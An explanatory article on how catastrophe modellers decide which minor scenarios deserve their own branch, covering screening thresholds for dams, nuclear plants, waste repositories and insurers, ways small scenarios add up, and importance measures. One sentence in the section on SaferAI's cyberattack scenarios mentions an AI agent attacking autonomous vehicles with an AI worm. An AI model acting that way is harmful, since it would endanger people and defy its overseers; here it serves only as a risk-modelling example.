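# How to decide which minor scenarios deserve a central place in a catastrophe model

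## What makes a scenario minor or central in a catastrophe model

A catastrophe model is a structured estimate of how likely a disaster is, or how much it would cost. Analysts build it from scenarios, each a sequence of events that runs from a trigger to the harm. For example, an earthquake cracks a dam, the crack widens, and the reservoir empties into the valley. Insurers have had such models for hurricanes, earthquakes and floods since the early 1990s. *Cambridge System Shock Risk Framework* (Coburn, Bowman and colleagues, 2013) describes how insurers use them to spread their risks and avoid ruinous losses. Nuclear engineers began using the method in the 1970s and call it probabilistic risk assessment. Dam owners and space agencies have their own versions.

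A catastrophe model can't have a separate branch for everything that could go wrong. A few scenarios get their own branch, with its own inputs and a line in the results. The rest are left out or grouped into a residual "everything else" category. Promoting a scenario means giving it a branch, and demoting it means removing that branch. Analysts need a rule for both because they can always think of another branch but rarely have the resources to add it.

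### Three questions and a list

The usual starting point is a definition from the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each scenario becomes a row with a description sᵢ, a probability pᵢ and a measure of damage xᵢ, and the risk is the whole set of rows:

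R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Each row is a category of events. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. The analyst decides where each category begins and ends, but categories must not overlap, or the same event would be counted twice. This choice affects which scenarios look minor, because splitting "pipe break" into forty kinds of break produces forty small rows without changing the plant's total risk.

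How to combine the rows depends on what the model's user wants to know. Adding the probabilities gives the chance of any harm at all. Multiplying each probability by its damage and adding the products gives the expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick reject expected loss as a definition of risk because it can treat a rare disaster and a frequent mishap as equal. A 1-in-1,000 chance of ten deaths and a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 0.01 expected deaths. They prefer to sort the rows by damage and add up the probabilities starting with the worst, which produces a curve showing the probability of at least each level of damage. If those two scenarios made up a whole model, the 10,000-death scenario would supply about a thousandth of the chance of any deaths and all of the chance of a thousand or more, so whether it is minor depends on the level of damage being considered.

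Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish frequency from probability. A frequency is how often something happens over many trials, real or imagined, while a probability measures how sure someone is. For example, "debris blocks the spillway once in 500 years" states a frequency, and an engineer may be more or less sure of it. Their fuller definition therefore replaces the single number pᵢ with a probability distribution over the scenario's frequency, which turns the one curve into a family of curves.

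### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree runs forwards from a trigger, such as a burst pipe, and splits at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard works or fails. Multiplying the frequency of the trigger by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that path.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. An OR gate marks a point where any one cause is enough, and an AND gate marks a point where several must occur together. If an analyst has no figure for how often a backup pump fails, they can work one out with a fault tree and enter it in the event tree. The University of Idaho's textbook includes this step in its instructions.

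An analyst could keep adding detail to either kind of tree indefinitely. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) use a desk telephone as an example and ask whether its analysis should go down to the screws, the molecules or the atoms. They call the stopping point the limit of resolution. If the model has to produce a probability, they would stop at component failures for which data are obtainable.

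Fault trees have a symbol, the undeveloped event, for a cause that the analyst has chosen not to break down. According to PTC's *Undeveloped Event*, a help page for fault-tree software, the symbol fits where more detail would not improve understanding of the problem, and the analyst can break the event down later if necessary. Making a minor scenario central in a fault tree often means breaking down an event that was left undeveloped.

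### Four places a scenario can hold

A scenario may be absent from the model, either because nobody thought of it or because modelers screened it out, deciding before detailed analysis that the model could do without it. The total is then calculated as if the scenario were impossible. A scenario may also sit in the residual category, where it adds an unknown amount to the total. It may have its own branch, or it may drive the headline result, so that the total rises or falls with the estimate for that scenario.

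A scenario that contributes heavily to a model's result should also influence decisions outside the model, but it does not always do so. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large attempt to quantify the risk of accidents at U.S. nuclear plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later appointed a panel to review it. The panel's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) noted that the study had found small coolant leaks, disruptions to normal operation and human error to be important contributors to the overall risk. The panel thought the Commission's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect that finding.

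The residual category also came partly from the dispute over the Reactor Safety Study. Critics had argued that any list of scenarios is finite while the possibilities are infinite, so the total risk could not be trusted however careful the analysts were. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list was incomplete and added a category for everything the analysts had not thought of. This changed the objection into a question about what probability to assign to that category.

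None of the unlisted scenarios in the extra row has happened yet, since any that had would have a row of its own, and this is evidence about how often they occur. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this record should change the estimate of their frequency. If their true frequency is φ per year and they occur at random, the chance of seeing none of them in T years is e^(−φT). Over 1,000 plant-years, that chance is about 0.00005 for a frequency of one in 100 years and about 0.90 for one in 10,000 years. The record nearly rules out the higher frequency but is only weak evidence against the lower one, so for very rare events the estimate depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand. This limits the method, though a stated number is still easier to dispute than an omission.

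Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, work from the opposite end. They start with a belief about the total, which comes from experience with similar systems, and take away what the known causes explain. If P_T is the total probability of failure and P_K the part from known causes, and if known and unknown causes are independent, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

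P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

Historically, the lowest failure rate for launch vehicles has been around one in 200 launches. If that is the right total for a new rocket, but the scenarios in its model add up to only one in 1,000, about four-fifths of the risk lies in the residual category. This estimate is no more reliable than the assumed total, and it cannot identify the missing causes.

Both methods deal with scenarios that nobody has imagined. A residual category can also hold scenarios that someone considered but judged too small for their own branch, and these are the candidates for a more central place in the model.

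### What promotion costs, and what a wrong omission costs

A new branch needs data and people who can interpret them. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Potential Failure Mode Analysis* (2019) says that an adequate list of the ways a dam could fail requires a thorough reading of all the relevant background documents on its geology, design, construction, flood and earthquake loads, operation and monitoring. The document is part of a manual that the U.S. dam agency shares with the Army Corps of Engineers. Because this work is expensive, the agency does not do it in full every time, and its analyses range from a screening level to a study by a whole team.

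The work grows quickly when a model covers more than one structure. Coburn and colleagues list more than 50 types of threat to the world economy, including some that insurers call "unmodelled", such as a volcanic eruption like Laki in 1783 or a meteorite burst like Tunguska in 1908. Detailed models of many of these threats would take significant resources, so Coburn and colleagues propose to fill in the framework step by step, in order of importance and perhaps of the need for better understanding. Vesely and colleagues describe how an expert can waste effort by following fascinating new questions about one part of a system further and further from what the decision requires. Essential information is then missing at the deadline, although the same effort could have supplied it.

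Complexity makes a model harder to review. Lewis and colleagues found it very difficult to follow any calculation through the Reactor Safety Study, which made peer review very difficult too. Poor presentation was partly to blame, but every added branch gives a reviewer one more calculation to trace. Naming a scenario also tends to raise the probability that people assign to it, so making a minor scenario central can distort the estimate it was meant to improve.

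But leaving out a scenario that matters can do harm, most directly by making the estimate of total risk too low. Everett and Dezfuli report that early in the Space Shuttle programme, the risk model captured only a small fraction of the risk that later came to light. They point to the losses of Challenger, where a leak past a booster seal led to the rupture of the external tank, and Columbia, where foam from the tank punctured the wing. In both accidents, one part of the vehicle damaged another in a way that had little to do with how the parts were meant to work together. Models based on the intended design tend to miss such interactions.

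A harmless omission can also become serious later. Vesely and colleagues imagine a model that covers events with probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 and ignores those of about 1 in 10,000. Engineers then duplicate the safeguards inside the model, so that failure there requires two independent events and its probability falls to 1 in 1,000,000. The ignored events are as likely as before, but they now dominate because the risks that made them minor by comparison have been reduced. Anyone who trusts the model will think the system is a hundred times safer than it is.

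Lewis and colleagues held that a model cannot be complete in the mathematical sense, and asked instead for reasonable assurance that its omissions make only small contributions. By that standard, they were unconvinced by the Reactor Safety Study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed negligibly to the overall risk. Their wording is somewhat ambiguous, since small contributions can add up to a large one.

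Four decades later, Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still considered incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He wanted broader and deeper models that included sabotage, failed infrastructure and recovery after an accident. But he would treat external events, the hazards that reach a plant from outside, only to the extent that they affect the overall risk. He argued that studying an external event's contribution to the system's risk generally allows important simplifications that studying the event's own risk would not.

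### A dam with a blocked spillway

We can compare the possible rules using a hypothetical dam that fails about 100 times per 100,000 years, or once every 1,000 years on average. It may help to picture 100,000 identical dams, about 100 of which fail in a single year. Every failure does the same damage, so the model only has to count failures.

| Entry in the model | Failures per 100,000 years |
|---|---|
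| Floods over the top | 60 |
| Earthquakes | 30 |
| Other | 10 |
| *within "other": blocked spillway* | *2* |
| *within "other": sixteen scenarios of 0.5 each* | *8* |
| Total | 100 |

The layout is close to real practice. Under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Engineering Guidelines for the Evaluation of Hydropower Projects* (2021), engineers look for ways a dam could fail in normal, flood, earthquake and "other" conditions, which include ice and sediment in the reservoir. One purpose of this search is to find scenarios that past reviews missed.

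A spillway is the channel that carries surplus water safely past a dam. In the example, debris blocks it once in 500 years. A backup gate should then release the water, but the gate fails 1% of the time, and when it does the dam fails as well. This is an event tree with one trigger and one safeguard:

1/500 per year × 1/100 = 1/50,000 per year = 2 per 100,000 years

Two details in the definition keep the sum accurate. A blocked spillway can also send water over the top of the dam, so "floods over the top" has to mean floods too large for a clear spillway. Otherwise, some failures would count twice. The 1% has to be the chance that the gate fails when debris has already blocked the spillway. A storm that washes trees into the channel might also cut the power to the gate, so a gate that opens 99 times out of 100 in routine tests on calm days might fail more often in such a storm.

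Someone who reads only the main entries sees 60, 30 and 10 and learns nothing about debris or gates. The blocked spillway accounts for two failures in every hundred, four times as many as any other scenario in the residual category, and an engineer could inspect the gate. Which test, if any, would justify giving it its own branch?

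## Thresholds for leaving a scenario out

Analysts usually screen out any scenario that falls below a threshold. The threshold can be an absolute frequency, such as one failure in a million years, or a share of the model's total, such as 1%. Analysts also screen out scenarios on qualitative grounds, when they can show that a scenario is physically impossible at the site or could do no damage there.

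The choice of threshold determines whether the dam's blocked spillway stays in the model. At two failures per 100,000 years, it is 20 times a cut-off of one in a million a year and twice a cut-off of 1% of the total, so it would stay under either. It would drop out under a cut-off of one in 10,000 a year, which the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) attributes to the Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for dams. Below that level, the Bureau sees less justification for reducing a risk or studying it further. The Bureau pairs this cut-off with an expected loss of 0.001 lives a year, which the blocked spillway would exceed if a dam failure killed more than 50 people. It presents both thresholds as broad advice.

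### Screening at a nuclear plant

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, describes the procedure for U.S. nuclear plants in *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*. Analysts start with a catalogue of about 68 hazards that could reach a plant from outside, about 50 natural and 12 man-made. They add any local hazards missing from the catalogue, then remove those they can rule out with little analysis.

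The first grounds for leaving out a hazard are qualitative. A tsunami can't reach a plant in the middle of a continent. Some hazards develop slowly enough for staff to protect the plant in time. Others are no worse than a hazard the plant can already withstand, or can't damage the equipment needed for a safe shutdown even at their greatest credible strength.

Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency also allows a hazard to be left out if the definition of another hazard already includes it. An engineer modeling the dam might wrongly strike out the blocked spillway on this ground because "floods over the top" seems to cover it. But that entry includes only floods too large for a clear spillway, so the blocked spillway would be missing from the model. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that recent U.S. licensing applications do not rely on this ground alone.

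The U.S. standard for nuclear risk assessments, ASME/ANS RA-Sb-2013, also requires engineers to confirm each exclusion by walking around the plant and its surroundings. At the dam, engineers might find fallen trees along the shore that could cause a blockage. At the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, analysts found that a blocked cooling-water intake was the largest contributor to the risk from severe weather.

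If these checks don't rule out a hazard, analysts can do a bounding analysis, which replaces the best estimate with a deliberately pessimistic one. They might assume, for example, that every aircraft that crashes on the site hits the reactor building. If the result is still below the cut-off, a realistic estimate would be too. If it is above, they know only that the hazard needs a closer look.

EPRI puts the cut-off at one in a million a year for core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel. Analysts may instead show that the hazard occurs less than once in 100,000 years and that the chance of core damage, once it has occurred, is below 0.1. At the limits, the two versions agree:

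1/100,000 per year × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000 per year

These numbers match the U.S. standard as the Nuclear Energy Agency summarises it, but the standard is more specific. Its values are means, and in the two-part test the frequency is that of the design-basis event, the severity that engineers designed the plant to withstand. Hazards come in many strengths, and the two-part test can miss the worst of them. Suppose a flood reaches the design level slightly less than once in 100,000 years and then has slightly less than a 10% chance of damaging the core. The flood passes the test. Suppose also that three in ten of the floods that reach the design level keep rising, drown the emergency generators and make core damage certain. The yearly frequency of core damage is then about

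(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1) × 1/100,000 = 3.7 per 1,000,000

or nearly four times the cut-off. Engineers call this a cliff edge, because a small increase in severity past some margin produces a sudden jump in consequences. EPRI tells analysts to use a lower threshold for such hazards, though it doesn't specify how much lower.

### From one in a million to one in a billion

The Nuclear Energy Agency, which belongs to the OECD, found widely differing cut-offs when it surveyed national rules, international guidance and a European research project called ASAMPSA_E. These are the ones for leaving a hazard out of a plant's risk model:

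| Rule | What analysts compare with the cut-off | Cut-off per year |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. standard | Core damage | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Older U.S. review of external hazards | Core damage | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| ASAMPSA_E | Fuel damage | 1 in 10,000,000, or 1% of the plant's total if that is lower |
| Canadian standard | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Swiss guideline | Core or fuel damage | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

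The Swiss figure is a thousand times stricter than the American one. The Canadian figure isn't directly comparable with either, because core damage does not always lead to a large release. The Agency also lists much higher figures, mostly between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 a year, but engineers use those to decide which events a plant must be designed to withstand, and rarer events can still belong in the risk model.

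Much of the guidance gives no reason for its thresholds. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency's rules say analysts may leave out a set of hazards that tend to occur together if it adds less than 10% to the frequency of large early releases from faults inside the plant. The Nuclear Energy Agency found no technical basis for the 10%. Ten such sets, each slightly under the limit, would together nearly double that frequency.

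The U.S. Department of Energy's *Frequency Screening Guidelines* (1996) states that no screening value is universally accepted. It uses one in a million a year for aircraft crashes as a benchmark for allocating resources. Below that frequency, a scenario is "safe enough" that analysts should put no more resources into it, although its risk isn't zero. This is easier to defend than calling the scenario negligible, but it suggests that the cut-off should vary with the cost of the analysis and the harm the scenario could do, rather than being a fixed frequency. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission is still working on the problem. In 2026 it proposed new definitions of the events that plants must be designed for, together with draft guidance on "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for sorting events into categories.

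Whether a scenario is left out also depends on which estimate analysts compare with the cut-off. Most of the rules in the survey don't specify whether to use the mean, the median or an upper bound. For example, one U.S. estimate for small coolant leaks in pressurised-water reactors ranges from one in a million to one in a thousand a year (5th to 95th percentile). If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the median is about one in 32,000 a year and the mean about one in 3,500. A cut-off of one in 10,000 a year would exclude these leaks if analysts used the median but include them if they used the mean.

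A fixed cut-off also goes out of date as plants become safer, because old omissions then matter more, as Vesely and colleagues showed. EPRI says that its values reflect the risks of U.S. reactors around 2015 and may need adjusting for newer designs. Consider a new reactor whose known scenarios add up to one core damage event in a million years. A hazard with a frequency just below one in a million a year would be left out under EPRI's test, but including it would nearly double the total. ASAMPSA_E's extra rule would keep the hazard in, because its frequency is well above 1% of the reactor's total, or one in 100 million a year.

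The case for leaving a very rare event out of a nuclear plant model is stronger when the event itself would do so much damage that the reactor would hardly add to it. An example is the impact of a meteorite more than 5 kilometres across, which the Nuclear Energy Agency puts at about one in 20 million a year. The Agency argues that analysts could ignore events with frequencies between one in 100 million and one in 10 million a year, because plant models already leave out wars and pandemics, which recur every few decades or centuries. This isn't convincing, since a war can damage a reactor and leaving wars out needs its own justification.

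### A cut-off for 10,000 years

The U.S. government made the cut-off compulsory for nuclear waste. *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the Department of Energy to exclude any event with less than one chance in 100 million a year from its main assessments of the planned Yucca Mountain repository. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), uses the same cut-off and requires the Department to consider events above it.

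An earlier wording of *Limits on performance assessments* expressed the cut-off as one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. This is the same rate, but it makes it easier to see why the number is so low. An event with a one in a million chance each year has about a 1% chance of happening within 10,000 years, which is hard to dismiss for a store that must last that long. The more recent text on FindLaw also requires the Department to project the effects of the included events beyond 10,000 years, and to assess earthquakes and volcanic activity subject to the same limit. Over a million years, even an event exactly at the limit would have about a 1% chance of happening.

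A compulsory cut-off stops endless disputes about far-fetched scenarios. But someone still has to estimate whether an event's rate is above or below the cut-off, and no one can directly observe a rate of once in 100 million years.

### Catastrophe losses at insurers

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) screened by share of the total when it designed a capital standard for large international insurers. The standard is meant to ensure that an insurer holds enough capital to survive a year so bad that it comes once in 200 years. In field tests in 2015, the IAIS asked insurers what they would lose in natural catastrophes and in six man-made scenarios. IAIS's *Insurance Capital Standard Calibration document* (2024) gives the results:

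| Scenario | Share of total net loss | Own place in the final standard |
|---|---|---|
| Natural catastrophes | 40.3% | Yes |
| Liability catastrophe | 31.0% | No |
| Pandemic | 14.8% | Yes |
| Terrorism | 5.6% | Yes |
| Credit and surety | 5.4% | Yes |
| Marine collision | 1.6% | No |
| Aviation collision | 1.3% | No |

The IAIS judged the marine and aviation collisions immaterial compared with the other scenarios. It did not publish a numerical threshold, but it kept credit and surety, so the cutoff must have been between 1.6% and 5.4%.

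Dropping the two collisions changes the result even less than their shares suggest. The standard treats the scenarios as independent, so they are unlikely to produce their worst losses in the same year, and it combines the charges for natural catastrophes (N), terrorism (T), pandemic (P) and credit (K) like this:

C = √(N² + T² + P² + K²)

For an insurer whose charges match the percentages in the table, C is 43.6. Adding the two collisions under the square root raises it to 43.7, or about 0.1%. The increase is small because squaring shrinks small numbers relative to large ones. By this measure, the IAIS made a sound decision.

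It is harder to see why the IAIS left out the liability catastrophe. Adding it would raise C by 23%, to 53.5, and the IAIS gives no reason for the omission. One reason may be that liability is hard to model. In IAIS's *Compiled Comments on Risk-based Global Insurance Capital Standard Version 1.0* (2016), the Swiss supervisor FINMA called latent liability, where claims emerge long after the insured activity, potentially material but hard to capture except in a generic way. FINMA still supported the scenario then under consideration, a wave of mass injury claims. The liability catastrophe accounts for almost a third of the reported losses, so it can't have been left out for being too small.

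### Choosing from 560 cyberattacks

Some modelers have to choose scenarios before they have any estimates to compare with a threshold. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, faced this problem when they set out to estimate how much large language models add to the damage from cyberattacks. They described each attack by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack), using options from existing lists. The actors, for instance, range from hobbyist hackers to the most capable nation states. The lists give 560 combinations.

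Murray and colleagues first narrow the candidate scenarios using historical data and plausibility. They prefer attacks that have been common, with a few novel aspects for variety, and remove unrealistic pairings such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site. They then look for scenarios that reflect how language models might change attacks, by giving attackers a capability they lacked, letting them attack more often (throughput), or making a previously impossible attack possible (novelty). Cybersecurity experts check the choices. The companion paper by Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, reports on nine models built with the method and advises against using their exact numbers for decisions.

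The method can find unprecedented scenarios that combine familiar elements, but it is likely to miss those that involve a new element. Suppose a known criminal group uses a language model to attack power grids at a pace that earlier defences could not handle. The group and the grid are both on the lists, and the novelty rule is meant to find this sort of change, so the scenario has a good chance of selection. Murray and colleagues also mention a stranger possibility, raised by experts, in which an AI agent attacks autonomous vehicles with an AI worm. The list of attackers includes only humans, so this scenario isn't among the 560. If someone added it, the historical rule would count against it before the novelty rule could help.

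Murray and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards historically common scenarios. They think it might be justified over their 12-month horizon because novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. That may have been a reasonable guess, but it estimates the residual category without giving a number, and the case for it weakens whenever AI systems gain abilities that the historical record doesn't reflect. They also decline to give a figure for total risk, because the detail needed for credible estimates came at the expense of breadth. They are right to decline, since their nine models leave out hundreds of combinations.

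### How small scenarios add up

The main objection to thresholds is that we apply them to one scenario at a time. In the dam model, a 1% threshold keeps floods, earthquakes and the blocked spillway. It removes the other sixteen scenarios because each causes only 0.5 failures per 100,000 years, or 0.5% of the total. Together, those sixteen cause eight failures, so the model shows 92 instead of 100. The threshold therefore removes four times as many failures as the blocked spillway causes, even though the blocked spillway was important enough to keep.

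A cut-off on frequency has the same weakness, because it applies to each hazard separately and doesn't limit the combined frequency of those left out. If all 68 hazards in EPRI's catalogue were just under a cut-off of one in a million a year, analysts could drop all of them and leave out a combined frequency of about one in 15,000 a year. A real plant is unlikely to come near this total, since many of the hazards can't happen there or are far below the cut-off.

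Subdivision makes the problem worse. If a scenario contributes a share c of the total and the threshold is t, an analyst can push it below the threshold by splitting it into n equal parts, where

n > c / t

The blocked spillway contributes 2%, which is above a 1% threshold. But if the engineer lists blockages by trees, ice and sediment separately, at about 0.67% each, all three drop out. The same can happen to the largest scenario, "floods over the top". Dividing it by month and by six ranges of water depth makes 72 scenarios, which average 0.83% each. If the failures are spread evenly among them, all 72 fall below the threshold and the dam's biggest risk is left out of the model.

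This can happen without anyone cheating, because careful analysts tend to distinguish more cases, and every distinction makes the pieces smaller. The 560 cyberattack combinations would average less than 0.2% of the risk each, so a 1% threshold would remove any combination of average size. Merging has the opposite effect. If the dam's sixteen small scenarios were listed as one scenario called "minor equipment and debris failures", they would make up 8% and pass easily. Whether a scenario passes the threshold therefore depends partly on how the analyst drew the categories. Qualitative grounds don't have this flaw. A tsunami is impossible in the middle of a continent, whether or not the analyst lists large and small ones separately.

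### Grouping, a cap and a remainder

Grouping related scenarios before screening them prevents a hazard from being left out because each of its parts falls below the cut-off. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes EPRI's advice to put tornadoes, hurricanes, straight-line winds and the objects they throw into a single high-wind group. Grouping is optional in that guidance, and its stated purpose is to save work.

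Analysts need a principle for grouping scenarios, or they can choose groups that give the answer they prefer. A sensible one is to group scenarios that defeat the same safeguard, since one repair or inspection could address them all. If seven of the dam's sixteen small scenarios end with the backup gate failing to open, they form a group totaling 3.5%, which is large enough for its own branch. Analysts can save further effort by treating every scenario in a group as if it were as bad as the worst one, but this overstates the group's risk. Grouping is less useful when the small scenarios have nothing in common.

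Capping the combined total of the omitted scenarios answers the objection more directly. The engineer lists the candidates from smallest to largest and drops them until their sum reaches, say, 2% of the total. At the dam, four of the sixteen can be left out, and the other twelve need branches or groups. Splitting a scenario doesn't get around this rule, because the pieces add up to the same amount as the original.

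None of the cut-offs in the Nuclear Energy Agency's summary is a cap of this kind. The closest is a principle in the Canadian standard that screening must not affect the assessment of risk. No one could comply with this literally, since removing any possible scenario lowers the total a little. With a cap, a reviewer could check whether analysts had followed the principle. A Department of Energy standard for nuclear safety has a looser test. It lets analysts omit an event only if including it would not change the picture of the significant accident sequences. Each of the dam's sixteen scenarios might well pass that test, even though together they add up to 8%.

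A cap requires an estimate for every omitted scenario. Upper bounds are the easiest to make, but their pessimism adds up. If the engineer puts an upper bound of two failures on each of the sixteen scenarios, the bounds sum to 32 when the true total is eight. The engineer then has to refine some of the estimates, preferably where the bounds are largest and the data easiest to get. Estimates can also be too low together. If several of the omitted scenarios depend on the same gate, and the gate is less reliable than anyone thought, the estimates for all of them will be too low and the true total may exceed the cap without anyone noticing.

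The last remedy is to move the omitted scenarios into a residual category instead of deleting them. The IAIS does this for catastrophes that have no charge of their own, including marine and aviation collisions. They fall under premium risk, the part of the standard that covers future insured losses in general. Modelers can do the same inside a single branch with a "leak" term, which stands for routes to an outcome that they have not modelled. Suppose an attacker has two independent ways into a computer network, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

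1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

A 10% leak for all other ways in raises this to

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.424

Murray and colleagues recognise the importance of the leak term but set it to zero for simplicity.

In the dam example, replacing the sixteen small scenarios with a single residual entry of eight keeps the total at 100. An engineer who needs only the overall chance of failure loses nothing by this as long as the eight is about right, but one deciding what to inspect would still need the separate scenarios.

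## How much of the total depends on the scenario

A scenario's contribution is its share of the model's total. The dam's blocked spillway causes 2 of the 100 failures, so its contribution is 2%. Anyone can read this number off the results, and the contributions of all the scenarios add up to 100%.

The blocked spillway's 2% share is small only because the backup gate opens 99 times out of 100, which the percentage alone doesn't show. The share also depends on what the model counts. An insurer that averages its losses over many years may get a very different list of main contributors from one that looks only at its worst year.

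### Four importance measures

Nuclear engineers test how much a result depends on one event by recalculating the total twice, once with the event impossible and once with it certain. They call a number that summarises the change an importance measure. The event is usually a basic event, one of the entries at the bottom of a fault tree, such as a pump that doesn't start or an operator who misses a step. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2013, defines the common measures in words. If R is the current total, R₀ the total with the event impossible and R₁ the total with the event certain, four of them are:

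| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) | (R − R₀) / R | The share of the total that would disappear if the event never happened |
| Risk reduction worth (RRW) | R / R₀ | How many times smaller the total would be if the event never happened |
| Risk achievement worth (RAW) | R₁ / R | How many times larger the total would be if the event always happened |
| Birnbaum importance (B) | R₁ − R₀ | How fast the total rises with the event's probability |

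At the dam, the event to test is that the backup gate fails when debris has blocked the spillway. The model gives this a probability of 1%. If the gate never failed, the total would drop from 100 failures per 100,000 years to 98. If it always failed, each of the 200 blockages in 100,000 years would destroy the dam, and the total would be 98 + 200 = 298. The four measures are therefore:

FV = (100 − 98) / 100 = 0.02

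RRW = 100 / 98 ≈ 1.02

RAW = 298 / 100 ≈ 3

B = 298 − 98 = 200 failures per 100,000 years

The Birnbaum figure is useful for estimating the effect of small changes. Each extra percentage point in the gate's failure probability adds 1% of 200, or two failures per 100,000 years.

The gate's Fussell-Vesely importance equals the scenario's contribution here because the gate matters in only one scenario. When an event appears in several scenarios, the measure adds their contributions. In the variant where seven of the dam's sixteen small scenarios also end with the gate failing to open, and assuming it fails 1% of the time in those too, its Fussell-Vesely importance is 2% + 3.5% = 5.5%. If the gate were certain to fail, the total would be 94.5 + 550 = 644.5, a risk achievement worth of about 6.4. Someone who looked at the eight scenarios one by one would miss the gate's importance because each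 scenario contributes little by itself.

Two of the measures contain the same information. Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, give the relation RRW = 1 / (1 − FV), so both always rank events in the same order. Risk achievement worth also depends on the event's current probability, p:

RAW = 1 + FV × (1 − p) / p

The gate's risk achievement worth is 1 + 0.02 × 99 = 2.98. If two events have the same Fussell-Vesely importance, the less likely one has the higher risk achievement worth. It makes the same contribution at a lower probability, so raising its probability to 1 increases the total more.

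A comparison with the earthquake branch shows how much the measures can differ. The 30 failures in the model come from assuming that a strong earthquake hits the dam once in 1,000 years and that the dam fails in 30% of those earthquakes.

| Event | FV | RRW | RAW | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate fails during a blockage | 0.02 | 1.02 | 2.98 | 200 |
| Dam fails in a strong earthquake | 0.30 | 1.43 | 1.70 | 100 |

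The earthquake event contributes 15 times as much to the total as the gate failure does. Yet the total would rise more if the gate were certain to fail than if the dam were certain to collapse in every strong earthquake. The dam already collapses in nearly a third of strong earthquakes, which limits how much its failure rate can increase.

Published values need some care because the literature does not always define the measures consistently, as Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory*. The NRC's glossary allows both risk reduction worth and risk achievement worth to be a difference instead of a ratio. As a difference, the gate's risk achievement worth would be 198 instead of 3. Risk achievement worth is also hard to apply to a trigger such as a blockage, which has a frequency instead of a probability and so can't be "certain" in the way a gate failure can. If the analyst takes "certain"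 to mean once a year, the total rises to 1,098, but the choice of a year is arbitrary.

### When one safeguard keeps a scenario small

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends using risk reduction worth to choose improvements and risk achievement worth to decide what to keep reliable. At the dam, a perfect gate would prevent only two failures per 100,000 years, while strengthening the dam against earthquakes could prevent up to 30. An owner with money for one improvement should probably look at earthquakes first. The maintenance crew should still look after the gate, because neglecting it could cause as many as 198 additional failures over the same period.

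Even partial deterioration can matter. If rust raises the gate's failure probability from 1% to 5%, while the weather, debris and spillway stay the same, the blocked spillway causes ten failures instead of two. The total becomes 108, and the scenario's contribution rises from 2% to about 9%.

One reason to give a scenario its own branch, even when it contributes little to the total, is that modelers can then update its estimate. If the gate's 1% is lumped into a residual category, an engineer who learns that the gate has started to stick has no input to change. With a separate branch, the engineer can enter a new figure and easily see how it affects the total.

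Nuclear regulators have run into the same problem with rules based on contribution. NRC staff reviewed proposed criteria for sorting plant equipment into high and low safety significance. Some studies of flooding inside plants had identified areas where a flood would have more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to core damage, but the criteria would have rated these areas as low. Such an area can contribute little to the total if its pipes rarely break. But that depends on the pipes staying sound, and a low rating can mean they are inspected less.

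However, promoting every scenario with a high risk achievement worth would go too far. The measure shows how bad it would be to lose a safeguard, regardless of how likely that is. By the formula above, a component with a failure probability of one in 100,000 and a risk achievement worth of 2 contributes only about 0.001% of the total. Good design produces many components like this, and a model with a branch for each would be unreadable.

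It makes more sense to look for a high risk achievement worth and some reason to think the safeguard could get worse. The dam's gate would qualify if nobody had tested it in a storm, or if one contractor maintained every gate on the river. A concrete wall with the same risk achievement worth probably wouldn't, so the engineer could leave it in the residual category and write down the strength that the estimate assumes.

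### The thresholds used at U.S. nuclear plants

The NRC's *Risk significant*, a short glossary page, applies the term to anything whose contribution to risk exceeds "a predetermined limit". It doesn't give the limit. The usual numbers come from the 2009 edition of the U.S. standard for nuclear risk assessments, which the longer NRC glossary quotes:

| What analysts are judging | It is significant if |
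|---|---|
| An accident sequence | It contributes more than 1%, or it belongs to the largest sequences that together make up 95% |
| A basic event | Its FV is above 0.005, or its RAW is above 2 |

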